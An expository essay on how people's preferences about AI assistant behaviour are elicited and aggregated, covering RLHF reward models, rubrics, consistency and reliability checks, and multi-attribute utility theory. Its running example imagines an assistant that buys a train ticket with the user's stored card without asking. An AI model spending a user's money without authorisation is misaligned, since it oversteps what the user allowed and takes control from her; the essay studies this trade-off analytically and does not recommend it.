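# Eliciting human preferences over AI behaviour with several attributes, and checking their consistency

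## What people are asked when they judge AI behaviour by attribute

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want, then turning their answers into something others can use, such as a ranking, a score or a rule. Market researchers use it for cars and phone contracts, and health economists use it for treatments. AI developers use it because nobody can write a formula for good assistant behaviour in advance, but most people can give an opinion on an example.

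People usually care about more than one thing when they judge an AI's behaviour. An answer can be correct but far too long, for example, or brief but slightly reckless. An attribute is any way in which AI behaviours differ that people may care about. A researcher can ask for a direct rating, which is one overall score for the whole behaviour. Alternatively, the researcher can ask about each attribute separately and compute an overall value from the replies, which is called a decomposed judgement. The two methods can give different results, and developers train AI systems on both kinds of answers.

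A user asks two AI assistants to book the cheapest train to Leeds after noon on Friday, and both book the right one. The fast assistant takes two minutes because it picks the ticket and pays with the user's stored card without asking. The careful assistant takes nine because it stops to confirm the train and again before paying. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 scenarios from everyday life and work, gives some reason to think people might prefer the careful one. In their free-text answers, participants leaned towards letting an AI do much of a task while a person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. But their willingness to delegate varied a great deal from task to task, and a general preference for approval doesn't show how many extra minutes people would accept when booking a train ticket.

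### How a verdict becomes a reward

The best-known way to train an AI system on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing an annotator two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's answers and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

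Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which every answer has a hidden score r and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. If the careful assistant's run scores 1.5 and the fast assistant's scores 1.0, the formula predicts that annotators will pick the careful run in about 62% of comparisons.

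The score stands for whatever aspects of the answer the annotator was using, so it doesn't commit anyone to the view that human values are literally a single number, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. But nobody records what those aspects were. Perhaps 62% of the annotators care about permission, or perhaps they read the nine minutes as a sign of thoroughness or disliked the fast assistant's tone. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the training signal contains only the label, without the dimensions that decided it or their relative importance, so the model has to rely on statistical patterns across similar examples. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Annotators often mark a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and developers then reduce the mark to one chosen and one rejected answer. Lambert reports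 that the Llama 2 team used the strength of the preference in training, and that the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

*CSPF* (2026) describes how a rise in aggregate preference can hide a decline on a particular attribute. For example, an assistant that becomes much faster but a little less scrupulous with other people's money might look better overall.

Overall verdicts can also look irrational when they are not. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, illustrate this with two self-driving car policies, one tuned for comfort and one for speed. When people compare the two overall, 60% prefer the comfortable one. Yet a majority prefers a fifty-fifty random mixture of the policies to either of them, which cannot happen if the appeal of a mixture is the average of the appeal of its parts. Separate verdicts on comfort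 and speed explain this preference, because each policy alone does badly on one criterion while the mixture is acceptable on both. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that researchers should break the overall comparison into questions about simpler criteria.

### Three ways to take the question apart

The most literal method is to score each attribute and weight the scores. Suppose a user scores the fast assistant 9 out of 10 for speed and 3 for respecting permission, and the careful assistant 4 and 9. She gives speed a weight of 0.4 and permission 0.6. The fast assistant then scores 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 and the careful one 7.0. If the weights are swapped, the fast assistant leads by 6.6 to 6.0. The two assistants tie when speed has a weight of 6/11, about 0.55, so a user who can't decide whether the attributes are equally important or speed matters a bit more hasn't settled which assistant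 she prefers. A weight also depends on the range of the attribute's scale, because it expresses how much a given change counts. If the speed scale ran from two minutes to two days, the same user ought to give speed a much larger weight.

AI researchers already ask questions of this type. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites SteerLM, a method that breaks quality into several controllable dimensions, as an alternative to a single score. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators score the same runs of an AI agent once for helpfulness and once for the risk in its tool calls, which are the actions it takes through other software. *RideWay* (2026) is the most similar to the errand example. Its raters see two agents complete the same ride-hailing task and judge only which was more efficient, meaning it took fewer avoidable steps, such as repeated tool calls or needless back-and-forth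 with the customer. The instructions encourage raters to declare ties.

Raters can interpret even a question this narrow differently. A rater who thinks the careful assistant's pause before payment was "avoidable" marks it down on efficiency, while one who thinks a payment always needs approval does not. The efficiency score then partly reflects the rater's view about permission, so a formula that adds the efficiency and permission scores counts permission twice. Adding the scores also assumes certain kinds of independence between attributes, which fail for a user who sees no value in speed once an assistant has spent her money without asking.

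In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between whole profiles instead of stating weights. One profile might be an assistant that takes four minutes, asks before paying and finds a ticket at £38, and the other an assistant that takes two minutes, does not ask and finds one at £31. The researcher varies the attributes independently of each other, and a statistical model then finds the weights that best account for the choices. The Bradley–Terry formula applies here too, with the score r now a weighted sum of attributes. Suppose the model estimates that each minute of waiting lowers the score by 0.2 and a request for approval before payment raises it by 1.5. One such request then offsets seven and a half minutes of waiting. In the errand, the careful assistant gains 1.5 for asking and loses 1.4 for its seven extra minutes, so the model predicts that respondents will choose it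 about 52% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF data resemble data from choice experiments, since annotators also choose between whole answers. But real answers differ in many uncontrolled ways at once, which makes it hard to recover the weight people give each attribute. Experimenters can control this variation, but only by using artificial profiles, and they have to trust that respondents read the whole profile and not just the price.

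A third method is to have people state or write criteria and to score outcomes against them. In AI training such a list goes by the name of rubric. Lambert reproduces one for a request to a museum curator for five obscure artifacts, with five items tagged as hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and five as looser principles (engaging language, no irrelevant detail). Another scheme he quotes gives each desirable item a weight from 1 to 5 and each pitfall −1 or −2. A user's rubric for the errand might run:

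- books the cheapest train after noon on Friday: 5
- asks for approval before spending money: 4
- finishes within five minutes: 2
- asks about something the user has already settled: −1

The fast assistant scores 7 points and the careful one scores 8. The careful assistant's score reflects that it asked before paying, but also asked the user to confirm a train that her instruction had already identified.

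An outcome either meets a criterion or fails it, so another person or a model can apply the criterion to outcomes the user never sees. In training, another language model usually does this. Often a language model also writes the rubric, as in the prompts Lambert prints, and then the weights are not any person's stated preference. The weights are evidence about human preferences only where people wrote, chose or at least checked the criteria.

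Whichever method the researcher picks, the list of attributes has to be right first. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which studies systems that build attributes interactively with their users, points out that assessing a finished set means considering the relevant dimensions nobody explored as well as the ones on the list. If the fast assistant bought a non-refundable ticket and refundability isn't on the list, no choice of weights will account for it, although a direct rating might well reflect it.

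### Coherence, stability and agreement between methods

Researchers have no independent record of what the user "really" wants from a train-booking assistant, so they judge the quality of the answers by their consistency. There are at least three kinds of consistency.

Logical coherence concerns how one person's answers fit together. The usual requirements are transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and dominance (nobody chooses an option that is worse on every attribute). An assistant that took fifteen minutes and then paid without asking should therefore lose to both of the assistants in the errand. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a dominance check. It paired requests to an AI so that one was meaningfully more harmful than the other, and compared the same annotator's ratings of the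 two on a 100-point harm scale. In 31 of 392 cases, about 8%, the annotator rated the less harmful request as more harmful by more than 15 points. However, the expected order came from the researchers' reading of the requests, so an annotator who disagreed with that reading would count as inconsistent. The same problem arises in the errand, because a user who finds confirmation requests insulting would not consider it worse to pay without asking.

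Retest stability is whether a person gives the same answer to the same question on another occasion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of the same pairs of answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one answer only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements. Ten people is a small sample, but the pattern is unsurprising, and many users would judge one answer only "slightly better" in the case of the errand.

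Convergence is agreement between two ways of eliciting the same preference. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two AI agents, one given a prompt in which a subject described her preferences and the other given data on her choices, by how often each matched her later choices. The choice-based agent did better for 46% of subjects and the prompt-based one for 28%, and their match rates differed by about three percentage points on average. Stating and choosing were therefore not interchangeable, and neither was better for everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues list a starker disagreement, the preference reversal, among their reasons for caution. In a preference reversal, which psychologists have known about since the 1970s, people choose A over B and then rate B higher.

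Someone who passes one of these checks may still fail the others. For example, a user might care only about speed on Monday, when she is late for work, and only about permission on Friday, when her card statement arrives. Her answers are transitive within each day, but Monday's answers contradict Friday's.

In the opposite case, a user gives the same answers every time, but her preferences form a cycle. Suppose three assistants take two, five and eight minutes, and the slower ones are more careful about permission. The user chooses the assistant that is more careful about permission unless it is more than three minutes slower, in which case she chooses the faster one. She therefore prefers the five-minute assistant to the two-minute one, the eight-minute one to the five-minute one, and the two-minute one to the eight-minute one.

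Stable and coherent answers can still fail to converge, or can measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" where others read it as "emotionally supportive". Retesting won't reveal this, because her answers reflect a real preference about a different quality. Answers can also converge without being stable. A user who gives an overall rating and then scores the attributes five minutes later may adjust the scores to fit the rating she remembers, and both may be different next week.

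Only the respondent's own raw choices can test whether her decomposed judgements are coherent. A weighted sum assigns each assistant a number, so the resulting ranking is always transitive, and with positive weights a dominated option can never rank first. The computed values would therefore pass a coherence test even if she had filled in the scores at random.

### How much agreement noise allows

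Studies of convergence often report a correlation, and noise alone will keep it below 1. Suppose every observed score is a true score plus an error, and the errors in one measure are unrelated to the true scores and to the errors in the other measure. On average such errors leave the covariance of the two measures alone, but they add to the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so it shrinks. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from true scores, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the size of the shrinkage in a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

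observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

The true correlation can be at most 1, so the observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the reliabilities. If direct ratings of a set of errands have a reliability of 0.7 and the decomposed judgements 0.8, that limit is √(0.7 × 0.8) = √0.56, or about 0.75. Two methods that measured exactly the same preference would then correlate at about 0.75. Squaring that figure leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, all of it noise. An observed correlation of 0.60 in the same study would correspond to a true one of about 0.80.

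The reliabilities can be estimated by correlating repeated measurements of the same quantity, as *Accounting for Experimental Noise* does for protein levels in yeast. For preferences, a retest serves the same purpose, provided that the preference has not changed in between. Reliabilities can differ sharply between attributes. When several annotators in *AgentBoundary* scored the same runs, they agreed exactly in 49.6% of comparisons on helpfulness and 91.5% on tool-call risk. These percentages measure agreement between people, so they cannot go into the formula, but they suggest that the two attributes are unlikely to have the same ceiling.

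Dividing an observed correlation by the limit set by reliability can give a poor estimate of the true correlation. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis comparing static and dynamic ratings of attractiveness, starts from an observed correlation of 0.70. The corrected value is 0.96 if both measures have a retest reliability of 0.73, but 0.83 if a different published reliability, 0.84, is used. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* found corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* provides a standard error for the corrected value, but computing it from published summaries requires strong assumptions, including normally distributed scores.

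The limit holds only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that measurement error can inflate or deflate a correlation, depending on the kind of error. Preference studies risk inflation whenever the same person gives the direct rating and the attribute scores in one sitting, since a good mood or a good first impression of the careful assistant will raise both. A correlation of 0.85 where the reliabilities allow only 0.75 would be a reason to suspect shared error or sampling luck before concluding that the two methods agree unusually well.

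## When judgements of separate attributes can be added up

A decomposed judgement can disagree with a direct rating even when neither is noisy. A user might answer every question about a train-booking assistant carefully and consistently, and a weighted sum of her answers could still misrepresent her preferences. Adding scores makes sense only if an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, pointed out that most procedures for rating people and products depend on such an assumption, often without stating it. Over the next decade, decision analysts worked out which assumption each formula needs, and later work usually cites Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) for the results.

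The formulas are either value functions or utility functions. A value function v ranks outcomes that are certain. Only the order matters, so doubling v or taking its logarithm gives an equally good value function. A utility function u also ranks gambles, by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. If one outcome's utility is halfway between those of two others, the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a coin for the other two. People who choose an AI assistant are choosing between gambles, because they don't know in advance how a particular run will go.

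### Adding up certain outcomes

An attribute is preferentially independent of the rest if a person ranks its levels in the same order whatever fixed levels the other attributes take. The definition also covers sets of attributes. Write y for the levels of the set, z for the levels of everything else, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". The set is preferentially independent if

(y′, z) ≽ (y″, z) for one choice of z implies (y′, z) ≽ (y″, z) for every choice of z.

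*Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) gives a car-buying example in which size is not preferentially independent of power steering. A buyer may prefer the larger of two cars if both have power steering, but the smaller if neither does, because a large car is hard to handle without it.

Checking each attribute alone is not enough to justify a sum. Winterfeldt and Fischer describe their own preferences about where to live. Whatever the other two attributes were, they preferred a farm to a city apartment, a 20-minute drive to work to an hour's drive, and having a high-speed transit line nearby to not having one. They ranked the farm with the long drive above the apartment with the short drive when the transit line was nearby, but reversed that ranking when it wasn't. Each attribute was preferentially independent, but the pair of home and drive was not independent of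 transit, so no sum of three separate scores can reproduce their ranking.

Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, found when a sum does work. If at least three attributes matter to a person, every set of them is preferentially independent of the others, and both the attributes and her preferences vary continuously, then she has an additive value function:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

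Two attributes need a further condition. Suppose a user cares only about how long a booking takes and how often the assistant asks for confirmation. She always prefers less time and always prefers more confirmations, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. She is also indifferent between the options in each of these pairs:

- nine minutes with one confirmation, or five minutes with none
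- five minutes with two confirmations, or two minutes with one

If her values for time and confirmations add up, the first indifference means that cutting the time from nine minutes to five is worth exactly as much to her as the first confirmation. The second indifference means that cutting it from five minutes to two is worth as much as the second confirmation. Cutting it from nine minutes to two must then be worth as much as both confirmations, so she must be indifferent between nine minutes with two confirmations and two minutes with none. If she prefers the nine-minute booking, no additive value function fits her preferences. The Thomsen condition requires this third indifference when the first two hold. It is named after G. Thomsen, whose theorem about three families of parallel lines in a plane is the mathematical basis of Debreu's proof.

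With a third attribute, such as price, the Thomsen condition follows from preferential independence. Suppose cutting the time from nine minutes to five is worth £3 to her. Because time and price together are independent of confirmations, this saving is worth £3 however often the assistant asks for confirmation. She is indifferent between nine minutes with one confirmation and five minutes with none, so the first confirmation must also be worth £3 at any speed.

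Her second indifference is between five minutes with two confirmations and two minutes with one. If we replace the five-minute booking with a nine-minute one that costs £3 less, and replace the single confirmation in the two-minute booking with a £3 discount, she should still be indifferent. Both bookings now have the same discount, and time and confirmations together are independent of price, so removing the discount from both doesn't change her preference. That leaves nine minutes with two confirmations against two minutes with none, which is the indifference the Thomsen condition requires.

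This argument requires solvability, which here means that some price exactly offsets a change in time. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that, in general, at least three attributes must be solvable if only independence is assumed, and at least two if the Thomsen condition is assumed as well. Yes-or-no attributes are not solvable, but when there are only two attributes and both are yes-or-no, preferential independence is enough for an additive value function. The Thomsen condition does not apply in that case because it compares three levels of each attribute.

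### From certain outcomes to gambles

An additive value function does not guarantee an additive utility function. Winterfeldt and Fischer give the example of a person whose utility is the logarithm of her value, u = log(v₁ + v₂). Her value function is a sum of one term for each attribute, but the logarithm of that sum can't be separated in the same way. Her utility function would be additive only if u were a linear function of v. Ranking outcomes that are certain can't establish that linearity, because it doesn't show how a person feels about risk. An additive utility function does guarantee an additive value function, because a certain outcome is a gamble with a probability of 1.

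Utility independence extends preferential independence to gambles. A set of attributes is utility independent if a person's ranking of gambles over it doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced the condition and showed that additive utility is a special case of what it permits. Winterfeldt and Fischer illustrate how it can fail. Someone certain to receive a colour television might choose a coin toss between winning $100 and losing $50 over a sure $15. Without the television as consolation, the same person might take the $15. The person prefers more money in both cases, so preferential independence holds, but their willingness to gamble changes.

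If a set Y is utility independent, the utility function has the form

u(y, z) = g(z) + h(z) · u_Y(y), with h(z) > 0.

The other attributes can shift the utility of Y up or down and stretch or shrink it, but they cannot reorder it. When each single attribute is utility independent of the rest, the result is the multilinear form. For two attributes this is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂,

where each uᵢ runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. With n attributes there is one term for every non-empty set of them, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 constants. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, give their impression that analysts often avoid this burden by assuming a simpler form.

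The usual simplification is mutual utility independence, which means that every set of attributes is utility independent of its complement. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, state the result, which they take from Keeney and Raiffa. A single constant K then governs all the interactions:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ),

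and K itself follows from the other constants, because u must equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. If K is positive, a good level of one attribute makes improvements in the others worth more. If K is negative, it makes them worth less. If K is zero, the formula reduces to the additive utility function u = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ, and the weights sum to 1.

The condition that makes K zero is additive independence: a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken singly, the same probabilities. Winterfeldt and Fischer credit the condition to Fishburn. For two attributes the proof takes a few lines. Let x⁰ and y⁰ be the worst levels, with u(x⁰, y⁰) = 0. A coin toss between (x, y) and (x⁰, y⁰) gives each attribute the same probabilities as a coin toss between (x, y⁰) and (x⁰, y). Indifference between the two tosses means that

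½u(x, y) + ½u(x⁰, y⁰) = ½u(x, y⁰) + ½u(x⁰, y),

and therefore u(x, y) = u(x, y⁰) + u(x⁰, y), which is a sum of one term per attribute.

| What must hold | Form it permits | Constants for ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Every set of attributes is preferentially independent (with two attributes, also the Thomsen condition) | Additive value | None beyond the ten functions vᵢ |
| Each single attribute is utility independent | Multilinear utility | 1,023 |
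| Every set of attributes is utility independent | Multiplicative or additive utility | 10, which determine K |
| Additive independence | Additive utility | 10, which sum to 1 |

### A task finished and an action authorised

Two yes-or-no attributes are enough to show the differences. In the train errand, let "finished" mean that the assistant bought the right ticket and "authorised" mean that the user approved the purchase. Suppose her utilities, obtained from choices between gambles, are:

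| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 100 | 50 |
| Not finished | 40 | 0 |

Finishing raises her utility whether or not she authorised the purchase, and authorisation raises it whether or not the assistant finished, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. Preferential independence implies utility independence here, because gambles on a yes-or-no attribute differ only in the probability of "yes", and she always prefers a higher probability. In *Graphical models for preference and utility* (2013, first presented in 1995), Bacchus and Grove make the same observation about an agent that wants to be healthy and wealthy.

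Now offer her two gambles. In one, a coin toss decides whether she gets both attributes or neither. In the other, it decides whether the assistant finishes without authorisation or gets authorisation without finishing. The chance of finishing is 50% in both gambles, and so is the chance of authorisation. But the expected utilities differ:

- both or neither: ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50
- exactly one of the two: ½ × 50 + ½ × 40 = 45

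She prefers the first gamble, so additive independence fails and no additive utility function fits her. The multiplicative form does. On a scale from 0 to 1, her constants are 0.5 for finishing and 0.4 for authorisation, and K must satisfy

1 + K = (1 + 0.5K)(1 + 0.4K) = 1 + 0.9K + 0.2K².

The non-zero solution is K = 0.5. The utility of getting both is then 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, as required. The last term, the interaction, is worth 10 points on the original scale. She still has an additive value function, because giving 50 points for finishing and 40 for authorisation scores the four outcomes 90, 50, 40 and 0, the same order as her utilities. A researcher who asked her only to rank the four certain outcomes would find no evidence against adding.

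The difference matters when someone compares AI agents by their average performance on each attribute. Suppose assistant A finishes without authorisation in half its runs and gets authorisation but fails to finish in the other half. Assistant B does both in 46% of its runs and neither in the other 54%. A is ahead on both completion and authorisation, by 50% to 46%. But A's expected utility is 45 and B's is 46, so this user should choose B. Ha and Haddawy construct a similar case, in which a plan with a higher expected score on both attributes has a lower expected utility. They prove that a higher expected score on every attribute guarantees a higher expected utility if utility is additive, or if the attributes are statistically independent within each plan. This user therefore also needs to know how often completion and authorisation occur together.

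Other people have the opposite preference and want the good things split between the possible outcomes. Winterfeldt and Fischer consider a coin toss in which one outcome is the larger of two sums of money and a 1973 Porsche, and the other is the smaller sum and a 1961 Volkswagen. They expect most people to prefer a toss between the larger sum with the Volkswagen and the smaller sum with the Porsche, since both outcomes are then fairly good. That preference corresponds to a negative K.

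### When finishing makes things worse

Suppose instead that the user resents anyone spending her money without asking:

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 100 | 20 |
| Not finished | 40 | 30 |

Finishing is now good if she authorised the purchase (100 against 40) and bad if she didn't (20 against 30). Finishing is therefore not preferentially independent of authorisation, so even an additive value function is impossible. Authorisation is still preferentially independent of finishing, because it helps both with finishing (100 against 20) and without it (40 against 30), so the condition can hold in one direction without holding in the other.

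No weight for "finished" can be right for her. A positive weight ranks an unauthorised purchase above doing nothing, and a negative one ranks an authorised failure above an authorised success. It is still possible to write her utilities as a formula with an interaction term. If F and A equal 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then

u = 30 − 10F + 10A + 70FA.

The effect of finishing is −10 + 70A, which is negative when A is 0. Ha and Haddawy show that utility independence requires this effect to be non-negative at every level of the other attributes. So a formula can be multilinear even though the preferences behind it violate utility independence, the condition that is supposed to justify using that form.

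Multiplicative formulas can also reverse preferences if an attribute has an unlimited range. In the two-attribute version, raising the first attribute is worth k₁(1 + Kk₂u₂) per unit of u₁, which becomes negative if u₂ goes far enough in one direction. In *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, Fishburn and Keeney (1975) prove more generally that if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the forms they study either reverse some preferences or reduce to the additive form. An analyst who fits a multiplicative formula to losses between £10 and £100 should be careful about applying it to losses of £10,000.

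### What an interviewer would ask

Each condition corresponds to a question that an interviewer can put to the user:

- For preferential independence of one attribute: "Suppose you authorised the purchase. Would you rather the assistant finished the booking or not? What if you hadn't authorised it?"
- For preferential independence of a pair: "The ticket costs £30. Would you rather wait two minutes with no confirmation or nine minutes with one? What if it cost £90?"
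- For the Thomsen condition: "You told me that nine minutes with one confirmation is as good as five with none, and that five with two is as good as two with one. Is nine minutes with two confirmations as good as two minutes with none?"
- For utility independence: "You authorised the purchase. Would you prefer a booking that takes nine minutes for certain, or an even chance of two minutes or twenty? What if you hadn't authorised it?"
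- For additive independence: "Would you rather have an even chance of both finishing and authorisation or neither, or an even chance of one without the other?"

To check mutual utility independence, the interviewer repeats the gamble questions with several attributes varying together, such as time and price. Bacchus and Grove note that she doesn't have to check all 2ⁿ possible sets of attributes, because certain groups of n conditions imply the rest. The n conditions she gets by checking each attribute separately don't imply the rest, and establish only the multilinear form.

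Winterfeldt and Fischer also describe a numerical test for additive utility. The interviewer describes an outcome with one attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. The alternative is a gamble that gives either the best level of every attribute or the worst level of every attribute, and the interviewer asks what chance of the best would make the two equally attractive. That chance is the attribute's weight. If utility independence holds, utility is additive exactly when the weights sum to 1. The user with utilities of 100, 50, 40 and 0 would answer 50% for finishing and 40% for authorisation. Her weights sum to 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the interaction between the two attributes.

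A few answers can rule a formula out but cannot prove it correct, because its conditions cover every possible combination of levels. People also make mistakes. Winterfeldt and Fischer therefore advise analysts to use comparisons that are easy to answer and give the person a good opportunity to break the condition. Someone who breaks it on an easy question, and can explain why, probably has a preference that the formula misses. Winterfeldt and Fischer warn that if analysts add scores when the conditions fail, the weights will depend on which options were used to estimate them, and some recommendations are bound to be wrong. The errors may still be small, and additive scores often correlate strongly with direct ratings in experiments.

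### Repairs and their cost in questions

The easiest repair is to redefine the attributes. The user who resents unauthorised purchases can merge "finished" and "authorised" into a single attribute, how the booking ended, with four levels worth 100, 40, 30 and 20. Once she has fixed the values of the best and worst levels, she only has to place the other two between them. Scores for price or speed can then be added if those attributes are independent of the merged one. However, each further yes-or-no attribute she merges doubles the number of levels, so merging five produces 32 combinations to judge.

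Another way to redefine the attributes is to write narrower criteria. Starting from 30 points, a rubric could add 10 for obtaining authorisation and 60 for finishing with it, and subtract 10 for buying a ticket without it. The sum reproduces all four utilities. Some combinations of these criteria are impossible, since an assistant cannot finish with authorisation it never obtained. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* points out that the standard theorem for additive and multiplicative utility assumes that every combination is possible, and proves that two more conditions are needed when some are not.

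Analysts can instead keep the original attributes and add interaction terms. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 45 pairwise interactions, or 1,013 interactions if larger groups are included. Few people would answer that many questions, so the analyst has to decide which interactions matter.

Generalised additive models provide a systematic way of doing this. They divide the attributes into groups, which may overlap, and give each group its own score:

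u(x) = u₁(x in group 1) + … + u_m(x in group m).

Attributes can interact within a group but not between groups. For the errand, one group might contain "finished" and "authorised", and another "finished" and speed, because speed matters only if the assistant buys a ticket. According to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), Fishburn proved in 1967 that adding up one utility per group is correct exactly when a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the combinations within each group. In the errand, the correlation between authorisation and speed must therefore make no difference to the person, provided that each keeps the same joint probabilities with finishing. Bacchus and Grove study a closely related condition, under which two sets of attributes are additively independent once a third set is fixed. They show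 that a graph can represent all such conditions for a given utility function, so an analyst can read the permitted groups off the graph.

The group scores have no fixed meaning when groups overlap. Suppose the first group's score for an authorised run is 10 if the assistant finishes and 5 if it doesn't. An analyst can subtract 5 from the first group's score for every finished run and add 5 to the speed group's score, then do the reverse for every unfinished run. The user's total utilities stay the same, but the first group's score for an authorised run is now 5 if the assistant finishes and 10 if it doesn't. It would therefore be a mistake to ask her for a group's score directly, or to read it as her preference about that group.

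Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing the neighbouring attributes at a reference level. An interviewer might say "assume the booking takes five minutes" before asking about combinations of finishing and authorisation. Each question then involves only a few attributes, which helps because people have difficulty comparing outcomes that differ in more than five or six. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) use yes-or-no questions that compare a partial outcome with either another partial outcome or a gamble. Putting the groups on a common scale still takes questions about whole outcomes, at most two per group.

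Their test case was a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and almost 62 billion possible configurations. A model with 13 groups of at most five attributes reduced this to 378 parameters. With 13 groups, setting the common scale takes up to 26 questions about whole outcomes. Choosing each question for its expected usefulness cut the initial error by at least half after 50 questions, while choosing questions at random cut it by at most 20% after 100. The answers came from simulated users who never contradicted themselves. The researchers also knew the groups in advance, and they name finding the right groups as an open problem.

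Dragone, Kumar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* that asking even a modest number of questions about whole outcomes is impractical for something as large as a travel plan. They show people one part at a time, such as a single day of the trip, and ask them to improve it while the rest stays fixed. Some preferences concern several parts at once, like wanting to alternate museums with beaches on consecutive days. The method assigns each feature that spans several parts to just one of them, so it ignores some dependencies between parts. Dragone and colleagues accept that this can lead to a worse plan, and choose the order of the parts to limit the loss.

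### Counting a means and its end

A list of attributes can pass every test of independence and still count something twice, most easily when one attribute is a means to another. Suppose a user wants an assistant to ask for confirmation only because it prevents unwanted purchases. An unwanted purchase lowers her utility by 60 points, and asking reduces its probability from 20% to 5%, so a confirmation is worth 0.15 × 60 = 9 points to her. If the interviewer asks how much confirmations matter, she may well answer 9. A formula that includes both "asks for confirmation" and "no unwanted purchase" will then give the assistant 9 points for asking and, on average, another 9 for the purchases it avoids.

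Her preferences between complete outcomes might be additive, with a weight of zero on confirmations once the result is known. The error arose when she was asked for weights and counted a benefit of confirmations that was already on the list. A more useful question is "Suppose you knew that the assistant would buy the right ticket. Would you still want it to ask?" If she says no, the interviewer should drop confirmations from the list, or keep them and drop unwanted purchases if nobody can observe the results. If she says yes, because it is her money, confirmations also matter to her in themselves, and their weight should cover only that part.

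### Interactions that come from the rating scale

Raters can also produce an apparent interaction by using a scale unevenly. Suppose someone rates the four outcomes of the errand on a ten-point scale:

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 6 | 3 |
| Not finished | 2 | 1 |

Finishing triples the rating and authorisation doubles it, so their effects multiply. Finishing therefore adds four points with authorisation and two without it, which makes the attributes seem to reinforce each other. This interaction disappears if we take logarithms of the ratings, because that turns products into sums. Winterfeldt and Fischer show that the multiplicative form is always equivalent to an additive one when the outcomes are certain, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the outcomes. Perhaps this rater values the two attributes independently and is reluctant to give high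 marks. A scale can also hide a positive interaction, since someone who has given 9 to a finished but unauthorised booking can add only one more point for authorisation.

No transformation that preserves the order of the outcomes can remove the interaction for the user with utilities of 100, 20, 40 and 30, because finishing improves the outcome in one column and worsens it in the other. The utilities of 100, 50, 40 and 0 have an order that is compatible with a sum. But the user's preference for the gamble worth 50 over the one worth 45 doesn't depend on how she uses a rating scale, so re-spacing the scale cannot account for it. The preference could still reflect her attitude to risk rather than any special value in having both attributes together. A researcher who has only ratings of outcomes that are certain should therefore check whether the order of any two levels reverses before reporting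 an interaction, and if none does, ask the rater to choose between gambles.

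## Decision analysts' tests of decomposed against direct evaluation

An additive formula can match a person's preferences closely even when its theoretical conditions don't hold. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists therefore tested how well such formulas worked in practice. Typically, they had each subject give both direct ratings and decomposed judgements of the same options, then correlated the two. *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* (Fischer, 1972) reports that average correlations in earlier studies were mostly between the low 0.80s and the high 0.90s, although in one study they were only in the low 0.60s.

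Decision analysts had two reasons to think that decomposed judgements might be better than direct ones. People can deal with only about five to ten pieces of information at a time, so someone who rates a car on nine attributes will probably neglect a few. Errors also tend to cancel out in a sum. If a person's scores on three equally weighted attributes each contain an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points, though mistakes in the weights reduce that gain.

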